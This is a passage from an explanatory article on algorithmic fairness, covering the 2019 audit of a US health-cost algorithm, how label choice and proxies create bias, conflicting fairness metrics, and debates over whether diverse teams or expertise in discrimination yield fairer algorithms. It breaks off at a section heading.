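# Diverse Teams, Expertise in Discrimination and Fair Algorithms

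## How unfairness enters an algorithm and who makes the choices

Hospitals, banks, employers and courts use algorithms to help decide who gets extra care, a loan, an interview or bail. Many of these algorithms are predictive models, which are programs that learn from past records to estimate things like the chance that a new applicant will repay a loan. Researchers have found cases where such models, and the software around them, treat some groups worse than others. For example, advertisements for highly paid jobs reached fewer women, and face recognition made more mistakes on women and Black people.

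People who want fairer algorithms disagree about who has to build them. Some want demographically diverse teams, while others want people who have studied how discrimination works, whatever their own background. Others would focus on better data, measurement and incentives, and still others want the people an algorithm will affect to share in the decisions. Most of these aims are compatible. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus (2020) asked computer scientists to work with social scientists and affected people, and also wrote that the shortage of women and minorities in the field "directly contributes to the creation of unfair algorithms". Their example was face-detection software that struggles with Black faces, probably because its training images showed mostly White people. This example identifies a fault in the data, but it would take separate evidence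 to show that a more diverse team would have prevented it.

"Builders" here means everyone whose choices shape an algorithm: those who set its goal, gather and label data, write code, test it and approve its release. Stakeholders are everyone with an interest in the system, including people who never use it but are assessed by it.

### From a goal to a label

One US health-care algorithm shows where people make the choices, because outside researchers obtained both its inputs and its results. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues published their audit in the journal *Science* in 2019 as *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*. Large health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems buy software to help pick the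 patients. By industry estimates at the time, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

Someone first has to choose the problem the algorithm will solve. The health systems wanted to reach the patients who would benefit most from the program, but benefit is hard to predict because it depends on how each patient would fare with and without the program. They assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, so they chose to predict need instead. They also hoped to save money. *Introducing the Team Card*, a 2025 paper on the governance of medical AI, traces the later trouble to this stage, when cutting costs competed with widening access to care as the definition of the task.

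The next choice is the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. The manufacturer chose each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Spending was a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of illness. It seemed reasonable because sicker people cost more on average, insurers record costs thoroughly, and no single number measures health. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies also built similar tools.

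Nobody has published an account of the meetings in which the manufacturer chose cost. The closest thing is *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, in which Passi and Barocas (2019) describe six months of fieldwork on a different product at a US e-commerce and media company, where one of them worked as a data scientist. A subsidiary they call CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. Its project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads.

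The business staff first agreed that a good lead was one that brought a dealer business, then narrowed this to a person whom a particular dealer would finance. The data scientists replied that too few dealers shared their approval decisions to train a model. The two teams turned to credit scores, which CarCorp had as rough ranges for about a tenth of its leads. Business analysts then offered a rule of thumb that a score above 500 greatly improved the odds of approval, and the task became classifying people as above or below 500. The models did little better than chance for people with scores near 500, and the company halted the project.

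Quality had become financeability, then a dealer's decision, then a credit score. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. Managers, analysts and data scientists each chose part of the chain, mostly based on what data they could get, and Passi and Barocas report that such formulations are "rarely worked out with explicit normative considerations in mind". CarCorp never released the model, so the case cannot show that the choices harmed anyone, but it does show that only a small part of the decision was up to the person writing the code. *FairTargetSim* (2024), which presents a teaching tool for choosing labels, describes the same gap, in which developers may take the label as given while managers do not see what it implies for fairness.

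### Data, features, tests and use

The manufacturer trained its model on insurance claims, which record the care that people received. When builders choose a dataset, they decide whose records the model learns from and what it can learn from them, although they often take whatever data the owners will share. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, find the phrase "biased data" too broad to guide a remedy and divide the sources of harm into six categories. For instance, a dataset may include too few members of a group, or it may include plenty of them but measure their outcomes wrongly. Collecting data on more members of the group fixes only the first problem.

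Features are the inputs a model uses to make predictions. The modellers gave this model age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but left out race. Even without race, a group's access to care can affect the predictions through other features. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors, although they are not relevant to stroke and instead identify people who see doctors often.

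Evaluators then decide what counts as good performance. In this industry they had settled on accuracy at predicting cost, which the Society of Actuaries used to compare the ten most widely used algorithms. Testers choose which records to hold back for checking and which groups to compare, but their tests can still miss a bad label. Passi and Barocas point out that if the test data were labeled in the same way as the training data, the test measures only how well the model predicts the label, not how well it predicts what the label is supposed to represent. For example, a model can pass every test of how well it predicts arrests and still be wrong about crime.

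The buyer makes the last set of choices. At the hospital in the audit, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically. For patients above the 55th percentile, the system sent their doctors background information and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

### What the audit found

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 primary care patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis. They used diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs to compare the health of Black and White patients with the same risk score.

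At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The researchers ran a simulation to show how this affected places in the program. They took the White patient just above the cut-off and the Black patient just below it, swapped them if the Black patient was sicker, and repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally healthy. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off under the original algorithm and 46.5% after the swaps. The second figure is an ideal, because the swaps relied on patients' actual health, which cannot be known in advance, but people often quote it as the result of a repaired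 algorithm.

The algorithm predicted costs as intended. Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same costs, at $5,147 and $4,995 a year respectively for the median score. But Black patients generated about $1,800 less in annual spending than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to wider research on the obstacles that come with poverty, such as transport, childcare and inflexible jobs, and on mistrust of doctors and doctors' own biases. Much of this is structural discrimination, meaning disadvantage that laws, institutions and history produce and that can persist even when no individual is prejudiced.

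Suppose one group spends $1,000 a year on care per unit of illness, and another, with poorer access to care, spends $700. A program admits everyone whose predicted annual cost is at least $8,000. Members of the first group get in at 8 units of illness, but members of the second need about 11.4 (8,000 ÷ 700). The program therefore rejects someone in the second group with 10 units, whose care will cost $7,000, while admitting healthier people from the first. This gap arises even though every prediction is correct, and the model can produce it without any information about group membership. A larger dataset of the same kind wouldn't remove the gap, but admitting everyone with at least 8 units of illness would.

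### What changing the label achieved

The researchers tested this remedy on the hospital's data. They trained three new models the same way, without using race, and changed only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
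| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group accounted for less of the total spending, so a buyer who cares mainly about spending might not want to switch.

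Doctors, who had the final say over many enrolments, corrected little of the algorithm's unfairness. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the program. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The national data extend the result beyond the original hospital, which matters because *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 article,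 cautions that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic centre.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, a 2025 study, supports the earlier finding about the label. It applied a new bias-detection measure to 1,024 patient records from this case, half from Black patients and half from White patients. Among high-risk patients, it found a significant difference between the two groups when the label was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions.

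### After 2019

The audit describes an algorithm as it was in the mid-2010s. According to NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study, the researchers hoped to put a better label into a future version and offered other developers free help. New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the product as Impact Pro, and told it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes the letter as calling the results unlawful "whether intentional or not".

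A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act forbids health-care providers to discriminate through decision-support tools. Providers had until May 2025 to comply, although the American College of Radiology found the government's plans for enforcing the rule unclear. The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age and similar traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The 2019 algorithm would seem to fall under that duty because it used age and sex. A tool with the same faulty label but no such inputs could go unidentified. A court later struck down parts of the wider regulation that concern gender identity, but the notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list the provision on decision tools among them.

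In July 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended "disparate-impact" liability (liability for unequal effects without intent) under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. HHS will still weigh statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination, and LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, notes that the change applies only to Title VI. But a rule about intent tends to miss unequal effects caused by a label that someone picked for convenience, which a rule about effects catches.

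More of the responsibility now falls on buyers. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) argues that the leaders who decide which tools a health system buys, deploys and monitors have the most direct leverage. Runquist offers them model clauses for vendor contracts and an equity checklist to complete before purchase.

### Three fairness metrics and why they conflict

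A fairness metric is a formula that compares a model's decisions or errors across groups. Write Y = 1 for a person who truly needs care, D = 1 for a person the algorithm selects, and R for the risk score. For groups A and B, three common metrics are:

- **Equal selection rates:** P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B). The algorithm selects the same share of each group.
- **Equal false negative rates:** P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, B). Among people who need care, it misses the same share of each group.
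- **Calibration:** E[Y | R = r, A] = E[Y | R = r, B] for every score r. People with the same score have the same average need, whichever group they belong to.

US employment regulators use a looser form of equal selection, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If an employer accepts 25% of women, it should accept at least 20% of men.

The metrics can conflict whenever need is more common in one group and prediction is imperfect. Suppose each group has 100 people, and the score is calibrated, so that in both groups a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of needing care and 0.2 means a 20% chance. In group A, 50 people score 0.8 and 50 score 0.2, so 50 people need care. In group B, 10 score 0.8 and 90 score 0.2, so 26 need care. The table shows three ways of using these scores. Where a rule selects only some of group B's low scorers, they are chosen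 at random.

| Rule | Selected in A | Selected in B | Needy people missed in A | Needy people missed in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select everyone who scores 0.8 | 50 | 10 | 20% | 69% |
| Select equal numbers | 50 | 50 | 20% | 38% |
| Miss equal shares of the needy | 50 | 74 | 20% | 20% |

No row equalises everything. The rules in the lower two rows select some people in group B who score 0.2 while rejecting everyone in group A with that score, which many people would also call unfair. The formulas don't determine which inequality matters most, so someone has to decide.

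Fairness tests also don't determine which outcome, Y, an algorithm should predict. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the algorithm for calibration. It came close to passing when the outcome was cost but failed when the outcome was illness. Kusner and Loftus raise a similar worry about lending. Among people able to repay a loan, a bank may approve the same share of those with and without disabilities, even though discrimination by employers has already left fewer disabled people able to repay.

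### Helps, necessary, sufficient

Arguments about who should build algorithms often confuse the claims that a factor, such as team diversity, is helpful, necessary or sufficient for fairness. A factor helps if fairer algorithms come about more often, or by a wider margin, with it than without it. Supporting that claim takes a comparison, which is why researchers have run experiments on programmers. A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a factor is necessary, meaning that no fair algorithm comes about without it, or that it is sufficient, meaning that it guarantees a fair result.

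Each claim also depends on who is supposed to have the ingredient. Expertise in discrimination, for example, is studied knowledge of how unequal treatment arises and persists. If every builder needs it, so does the CarCorp data scientist who spent his days reconciling credit-score ranges. If only the team as a whole needs it, one informed colleague with a say over the label might be enough. If it can come from anywhere in the process, a hospital's purchasing committee or an outside auditor could supply it.

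The health-cost algorithm is often the first example given in these arguments, including in a commentary by the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, but it supports some of them better than others. Researchers had known for at least two decades that less is spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. That knowledge was applied to the algorithm only after its release, through an outside audit. The existing expertise was not enough without researchers who had access to the algorithm's workings and a manufacturer willing to try another label.

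It is harder to show that expertise was necessary. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) suggests that developers could run standard bias tests on several candidate labels before choosing one. Such a routine check might have revealed the gap to people who knew nothing of its history, though someone would still have had to think of comparing patients by race and using illness as the measure.

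Obermeyer and colleagues describe the algorithm's data, label and results, but not the people who built it, so the case provides no information about team diversity. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists may have missed how unequal access would distort costs, that compliance staff may have lacked the training to audit for it, and that doctors may have accepted low scores without question. These are plausible guesses, but nobody has interviewed any of the three groups.

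## The case that diverse teams build fairer algorithms

Team diversity means that the people building an algorithm differ in traits such as gender, race, disability or sexual orientation. Those who expect diversity to make algorithms fairer usually begin by pointing out how little of it there is. *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, collected the figures available at the time. Women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google, and 18% of authors at the leading AI conferences. Black people made up 2.5% of the workforce at Google and 4% at both Facebook and Microsoft.

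West and colleagues call this shortage and the bias in AI products "two versions of the same problem". A few companies and elite universities build most large systems, and their staff are mostly white, well-off and male. The products tend to fail the same groups that these workplaces exclude or mistreat.

Advocates' clearest example is Amazon's experimental hiring tool. It learned to prefer certain applicants from the company's past hiring, and it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" or named an all-women's college. Engineers made the system treat those terms neutrally, but they could not be sure that it would stop disadvantaging women, and Amazon abandoned it. Past hiring had shaped the model, which would then have helped to choose the next workforce. We learn less from this example about the people who built the tool, because a team with more women would have had the same CVs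 to train it on, though it might have questioned them sooner.

West and colleagues treat addressing workforce diversity as necessary but not sufficient for tackling bias in technical systems. They write that doing so "requires addressing workforce diversity", but they also call for trials before release, independent audits, a wider range of academic disciplines and a decision about whether to build some systems at all.

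### What advantaged people overlook

In *The Power Chapter*, the first chapter of *Data Feminism*, D'Ignazio and Klein (2020) explain how builders can cause harm without meaning to. They ask the reader to picture a straight white man with technical qualifications who lives in the United States. Lenders want his business, and his social security number never holds up a job application. He doesn't notice these arrangements because they make his life easy, and he struggles to imagine life without them. He lacks lived experience, or first-hand knowledge, of the harms in question.

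D'Ignazio and Klein call this weakness the "privilege hazard". It matters more when a whole group shares it, because colleagues cannot correct each other. D'Ignazio and Klein conclude that a field dominated by elite white men would be very unlikely to find bias in its systems before release.

Their main example is Joy Buolamwini, a Ghanaian-American graduate student at MIT who was using face-analysis software for a class project. The software detected her lighter-skinned collaborators but not her. It did detect a face she had drawn on her hand, and it detected her when she put on a white mask. She found that one widely used set of test photographs was 78% male and 84% white. Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru then tested three commercial systems and found them up to 44 times more likely to misclassify darker-skinned women than lighter-skinned men.

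More varied photographs would improve detection, but D'Ignazio and Klein doubt that this always benefits the people photographed. They describe a deal in which Zimbabwe's government agreed to supply images of faces to CloudWalk, a Chinese company, in return for surveillance equipment. After Buolamwini and Gebru published their results, an Indigenous military veteran wrote that he hoped the software would fail on his face too, because police might use it at protests. On this view, a colleague from a heavily policed group might object to the whole product, while other engineers would think only about reducing its error rate.

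D'Ignazio and Klein also limit their claim. They suggest that teaching engineers about structural oppression would make the shortage of women "very slightly less of a problem", and they call better representation "window dressing" unless institutions also change. In *Data Feminism for AI* (2024), they restate the book's principles for AI research and propose two more, on environmental impact and consent.

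In *I Unintentionally Created a Biased AI Algorithm 25 Years Ago*, MacCormick (2023) recalls how he made this oversight himself. In 1998, he was a doctoral student writing software to track a person's head on video. He built a statistical model of skin colour from photographs of his own face and hand and those of two or three people who happened to be in the building, all of them white. His adviser later asked him to demonstrate the system to visiting executives. They were Japanese, and as they walked in he realised that the tracker might fail on them, although it ended up working reasonably well.

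MacCormick knew that skin colour varies, but he did not think about it until the executives arrived. A colleague with darker skin might have prompted him earlier, or might have appeared in the photographs. Reading the finished model would not have revealed the problem, because it was a grid of 12 numbers. A rule that every tracker must work on a range of skin colours could also have caught it, so the story supports the claim that diversity helps, but not that it is necessary. MacCormick notes that women earn only about 23% of North American computer science doctorates, and Black and Latino students about 3%. Many teams will therefore lack members of these groups for years, and he concludes that everyone in the room is responsible for preventing bias.

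Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara (2020), in *No computation without representation*, apply the argument to fairness researchers. They listed experiments from two 2019 conferences on AI ethics and found that 44 of 57 concerned race or gender. Yet in a 2018 survey of 169 North American programs that grant computing doctorates, 77.7% of computer science students were men, 2.0% were Black and 1.7% were Latino. (Most of the students came from abroad, so these shares are hard to compare with the US population.)

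Kuhlman and colleagues think diversity matters because fairness metrics contain so little context. Suppose a hospital treats equal shares of two groups, so it passes a test for equal selection. If doctors are less willing to trust one group with pain medication, its members may still fare worse. Researchers have to suspect this problem before they can look for it, and Kuhlman and colleagues expect a more diverse field to be better at suspecting it.

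They also argue that more diverse designers would have helped avoid several known failures, including those in face recognition and the health-cost algorithm. The argument is stronger for face recognition. The software failed when Buolamwini used it, and it would have failed the same way if she had worked for the company that made it. No patient could have noticed the bias in the health-cost algorithm from her own score, because it appeared only when researchers compared thousands of patients. A Black engineer at the manufacturer might have known that Black patients often receive less care, but she would still have had to connect that knowledge to the choice of label.

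### Two ways a diverse team could do better

In *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021) complain that people who call for diversity rarely explain how it is supposed to work. "Sociotechnical" means that they treat an algorithm together with the people and institutions that make and use it. They draw two mechanisms, which have different requirements, from research in psychology, philosophy and organisational science.

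One way diversity can help a team is by combining what different people know. Some tasks demand more knowledge than any one person has. People with similar backgrounds tend to have the same strengths and gaps, so adding another of them contributes little, while people with different backgrounds can fill each other's gaps. Suppose a system has ten possible faults. Two similar reviewers each spot the same six, so together they find six. Two weaker reviewers spot only five each, but just one fault is common to both, so together they find nine.

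This mechanism has two conditions:

- The social difference must go with a difference in knowledge or skill that matters for the task. A team can vary in race and gender while all its members know much the same things, for instance because they took the same courses.
- The task must leave room for different approaches. If it is simple, or if someone has already fixed every step, members have no chance to use what they know.

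A diverse team can help decide what an algorithm should do. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga give the example of software that advises students on courses. Human counsellors also encourage students and calm their worries, which may matter most to those who are the first in their family to attend university. A team that includes experienced counsellors and student advocates is more likely to see that prediction cannot replace this support.

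The second mechanism works through what people expect of each other, and it can operate even when team members know the same things. People tend to assume that those who look like them also think like them, so they leave out information they believe everyone has. Visible difference weakens that assumption, so they share more. People in a uniform group also feel pressure to agree with what they take to be the group's view, and they resent dissent more when it comes from someone like themselves. They find it easier to disagree in a mixed group. Finally, people trust members of their own group more readily, which leads them to accept claims too quickly and settle on an answer too soon. They check claims more carefully in mixed groups.

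Both mechanisms require members to work together and to know or assume something about each other's identity. Neither has much chance to operate when programmers work alone on a task that someone else has fully specified, which matters when interpreting experiments on such programmers.

Both mechanisms also depend on the workplace. Diversity is more likely to improve performance where team members are open to difference, power is fairly equal and leaders support people from marginalised groups. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga warn that without these conditions, a company that adds a few people from excluded groups and waits for better results may be setting those people up to fail.

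In experiments by the psychologist Katherine Phillips and colleagues, diverse groups solved problems more accurately but felt less comfortable and less sure of their work. This discomfort may not matter in a short experiment, but in a real organisation it can lead the dominant group to keep newcomers out or undervalue their contributions. Hofstra and colleagues analysed three decades of US doctoral dissertations and found that students from underrepresented groups were more likely to produce new ideas, but that their academic careers benefited less from these ideas. Diverse groups may also take longer to agree, which is a problem for a company with a launch deadline.

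Fazelpour and De-Arteaga report that reviews combining many studies of real and experimental teams find mixed effects of social diversity on performance, from positive to slightly negative. The effects could be mixed because the mechanisms are real but need conditions that many teams lack, or because diversity makes little difference and the results vary for other reasons. Studies would need to measure those conditions along with performance to distinguish the two explanations.

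### What counts as a diverse team

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga distinguish three concepts of diversity, mainly following work by Daniel Steel and colleagues in the philosophy of science. The first is balance between groups, which is greatest when every group has an equal share of the team. It suits teams that want to bring many perspectives to a problem. The second is how closely a team matches a population, which suits bodies that speak for the public. The third gives extra weight to groups that have been shut out of power. It can serve justice, and it fits the idea in standpoint theory that disadvantaged people can reach a better understanding of an institution than those who benefit from it.

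The three can rank the same teams differently. For example, a population might have four ethnic groups with shares of {0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2}, where the first group is dominant and the fourth has long been excluded from important decisions. Team 1 has three members from the first group and one each from the second and third, so its shares are {0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0}. Team 2 has one member each from the second and third groups and three from the fourth, so its shares are {0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6}.

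Researchers often measure balance with Blau's index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. For Team 1 it is:

1 − (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0²) = 1 − 0.44 = 0.56

This is the chance that two random picks from the team, with the first person put back before the second pick, come from different groups. Team 2 also scores 0.56 because it has the same shares in a different order, and the index doesn't depend on which group has which share.

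To measure match, add up the absolute differences between the team's shares and the population's, then halve the total. The result is the total variation distance, and 0 means a perfect match. For Team 1 it is (0.2 + 0 + 0 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.2, and for Team 2 it is (0.4 + 0 + 0 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.4. Team 1 is therefore closer to the population. (In their preprint Fazelpour and De-Arteaga suggest that Team 2 might be the more representative, which appears to be a slip.)

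Few measures give weight to excluded groups. A simple one is the share of members from outside the dominant group, and Team 2 scores far higher on it. The table adds two more teams for comparison, one with equal shares and one that mirrors the population.

| Team | Balance (Blau's index, higher is more diverse) | Distance from the population (lower is more diverse) | Members from outside the dominant group |
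|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1: {0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0} | 0.56 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Team 2: {0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6} | 0.56 | 0.40 | 100% |
| Equal shares: {0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25} | 0.75 | 0.15 | 75% |
| Mirror of the population: {0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2} | 0.72 | 0 | 60% |

The team with equal shares is the most balanced, the team that mirrors the population is the most representative, and Team 2 gives the most weight to excluded groups. Anyone who sets a diversity target therefore has to decide what the target is for. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga give the example of a public panel on whether courts should use software to predict reoffending. Black, Latino and Indigenous people could reasonably claim more seats than their share of the US population, because the justice system has harmed their communities more than others. Readers of a study that reports only Blau's index could not tell such a panel from one that the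 dominant group controls.

### From representation to shared expertise

In *A feeling for the algorithm*, the philosophers Stinson and Vlaad (2024) think the popular argument for diversity is too weak and try to build a stronger one. They begin with a viral video from 2017, where an automatic soap dispenser works for a white man but does not respond to a Black man's hand until he holds a white paper towel under it. Some viewers said a dark-skinned employee would have found the fault before the product went on sale. Others answered that anyone who thought to test different skin tones could have found it.

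Stinson and Vlaad accept that representation helps in a case like this. Computer scientists commonly test programs on themselves first, and the three most-cited papers on face recognition all include their authors' faces among the test images. But most AI does not respond to skin, and a small company cannot employ someone from every group its product might fail. A single hire with no allies or power changes little, and may know no more than anyone else about the problems other groups face.

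Their alternative is "emergent expertise", which is knowledge that a group produces by working together and that none of its members had alone. It combines technical skill with what they call standpoint expertise, which people develop by living in a particular social position and reflecting on it. Stinson and Vlaad set four conditions:

1. Some members have the relevant technical expertise.
2. Some members have the relevant standpoint expertise.
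3. Some members have a degree of both, so that they can help the others understand each other.
4. The members talk to each other across these kinds of expertise.

Even a group that meets all four may produce nothing new.

Stinson and Vlaad take AIDS research in the late 1980s as their model. Gay activists knew how the disease was spreading in their communities, and they learned enough medical vocabulary to argue with researchers about clinical trials. The researchers wanted tightly controlled trials that would answer scientific questions cleanly, while the activists wanted treatments to reach people who were dying. Together they developed a more practical kind of trial, which Stinson and Vlaad believe neither side would have created alone.

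They apply the idea to body scanners at US airports. Before a traveller steps in, a staff member presses a pink or blue button, depending on which sex they think the traveller is. The machine then compares the traveller's body with a female or male model, and for many trans people either choice can set off an alert. Trans travellers worked out the pattern by comparing their experiences and learning about the buttons. To avoid the problem, a designer would have needed to know about AI, security staff's work and the variety of trans people's bodies.

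These cases are better evidence for cooperation between people with different knowledge than for a particular kind of hiring. The AIDS activists did not work for the drug companies or the laboratories, and the travellers did not work for the scanner's manufacturer. Stinson and Vlaad also allow that a designer could learn enough about trans people's bodies through research, and that a white senior engineer who has read critical race theory could help colleagues understand each other. In their theory, certain knowledge is necessary, and belonging to a group is one common way to acquire it.

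Proponents also cite computer simulations. Lu Hong and Scott Page found in 2004 that randomly chosen groups of simulated problem-solvers did better on average than groups of the best individual performers. Patrick Grim and colleagues later found that experts sometimes do better when their ability carries over to related problems. The simulated problem-solvers differ in how they search for solutions but have no race or gender, so the results are evidence about the value of using different methods, not about whether demographically diverse teams use more of them.

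In hiring, Stinson and Vlaad favour balance or extra weight for excluded groups, at least at first, because matching the population can mean continuing to add people from groups that are already well represented. Depending on the target, women's share of computing jobs might be too low if it is under 37% (their highest ever share of US computer science degrees), 50% (an even balance) or 52% (their share of the general population). If diversity means departing from a male norm, even 99% would be too low, although Stinson and Vlaad know of no program with that aim.

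### What people on AI teams report

de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, asked people who build AI what diversity had done for their projects. In June and July 2024 they questioned 25 professionals from four teams at one large software company in Brazil and Portugal. The teams were working on sign-language translation, models for an oil and gas company, language models for education, and face recognition for a cosmetics company. The researchers grouped the answers into six roles for diversity.

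| Role of diversity | What participants described |
|---|---|
| Bringing perspectives that reveal bias | A deaf colleague led the team to rethink how people would interact with the product |
| Building empathy | Developers tended to focus on deadlines until the social effects of their work became personal |
| Addressing systemic discrimination | Teams without racial variety could be slow to notice that computer vision fails on darker skin |
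| Making decisions more inclusive | Early plans to include people with reduced mobility or visible conditions led to fairer training data |
| Combining expertise on complex problems | One team revised its dataset to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches of skin |
| Acting as a safeguard | Fairness reviews had more substance when people with different experiences took part |

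In the most specific examples, a person's experience is closely linked to the product. One participant said that having a deaf colleague "completely changed the way we worked". This fits Fazelpour and De-Arteaga's first mechanism, in which social difference helps when it brings knowledge the task needs. Other answers were more general, such as the view that teams without diversity are more likely to build biased systems.

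De Souza Santos and colleagues recorded participants' perceptions. They did not measure how fair the four systems were or compare them with the work of less diverse teams. They recruited people who were available and willing, then asked them to suggest colleagues. Twenty of the 25 participants were White and one was Black, so the comments about race come mostly from people outside the groups concerned. Participants knew that the topic was fairness and could not answer anonymously. None reported conflict within their teams, although other studies of diverse software teams have found it. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have given the answers that seemed most acceptable.

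### Fair hiring as a separate reason

An employer should not turn away or mistreat qualified women or Black applicants, whatever effect they would have on its algorithms. West and colleagues make this point when they write that the harm to excluded workers is reason enough to act. This argument would hold even if diverse teams built no fairer software, so the injustice of biased hiring does not show that fairer hiring would produce fairer software.

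Advocates disagree about how much to rely on the argument that diversity improves results. Stinson and Vlaad emphasise it because they think AI practitioners rarely respond to appeals to fairness, and they hope that fairer workplaces will follow as a side effect. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga warn against the "business case", in which an employer values diversity only as far as it improves performance. Such an employer treats a uniform workforce as normal and expects people from excluded groups to justify their presence by being useful. The business case may also be self-defeating, because Fazelpour and De-Arteaga find that the gains are most likely in workplaces that already value diversity for other reasons.

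## The case that builders must know how discrimination works

A person can suffer discrimination without knowing how it comes about, and a person can study how it comes about without suffering it. Some researchers think that the case for diverse teams overlooks this difference. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Belonging to a disadvantaged group does not by itself teach anyone how discrimination comes about.
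2. Builders need to know how discrimination comes about in order to choose goals, labels, data and tests well.
3. So a company that hires a diverse team without also securing this knowledge has not done enough.

The relevant knowledge comes from fields such as sociology, history, law, economics and psychology, and people of any background can acquire it. Diversity may still help, and expertise may not be enough, since managers can ignore an expert as easily as anyone else.

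### Racial literacy

In *Advancing Racial Literacy in Tech* (2019), Daniels, Nkonde and Mir make this case about race. They wrote it for Data & Society, a research institute in New York. They describe racial literacy as a skill that people can develop, with three foundations:

- an intellectual understanding of how structural racism works in algorithms and other technology
- the emotional intelligence to resolve racially stressful situations at work
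- a commitment to act to reduce harm to communities of colour.

The intellectual part consists of six concepts:

1. Racism is a current problem, not a historical one.
2. Race intersects with class, gender and sexuality.
3. People learn racial identities from social practices.
4. People need a vocabulary to discuss race, racism and antiracism.
5. People have to interpret racial codes and practices accurately.
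6. "Whiteness" has a symbolic value in society.

The list draws on the work of the sociologist France Winddance Twine, who developed the idea of racial literacy by studying white parents of Black children in Britain. So racial literacy was, from the start, something people could learn about a group they did not belong to.

An example from online advertising shows what the fifth concept could mean for a builder. A colleague of Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, typed her name into a search engine and saw an advertisement that asked whether she had been arrested. She never had been. Sweeney then established a pattern by collecting thousands of advertisements that appeared beside searches for first names. Names that parents mostly give to Black babies brought up advertisements suggesting an arrest record 81–86% of the time on the Reuters site and 92–95% of the time on Google. Names associated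 with white babies did not show the same pattern. The software worked as its makers intended, but they had not considered that first names signal race.

Daniels and colleagues criticise the three usual remedies. They accept that diverse teams bring measurable benefits, but point out that technology companies have failed to hire them. People in the industry also told them that talk of "diversity and inclusion" is often a way to avoid talking about race, and that the few Black and Latino employees end up educating their colleagues and managers on top of their own jobs. They consider ethics programmes that leave out race incomplete. Implicit-bias training usually relies on a test of how strongly people associate a group with good or bad words. Daniels and colleagues think two decades of such tests have achieved little, and that telling people their brains are "hard-wired" for bias doesn't show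 them what they can do about it.

They offer less evidence for their remedy, racial literacy. They write that it has proved effective in medicine and cite work with medical and nursing schools, but they report no trial with people who build software. Even if knowing how discrimination works is relevant to building software, training may not change what people build.

They also go beyond the three-step argument by calling racial literacy an "essential, necessary skill" for everyone involved in designing, developing and deploying technology. Quartz's *"Color-blindness" is a bad approach to solving bias in algorithms* extends this claim to workers of all racial and ethnic backgrounds. The article suggests that builders ask how racial bias might influence the product, which existing racial structures might affect the design, and how the team's racial make-up shapes its view of how people will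 use the product. It applies these questions to SketchFactor, an app on which users reported "sketchy" parts of town so that others could avoid them. If many users are afraid of Black neighbourhoods, such an app will mark those neighbourhoods as places to avoid, whatever its developers intended.

### What belonging to a group teaches

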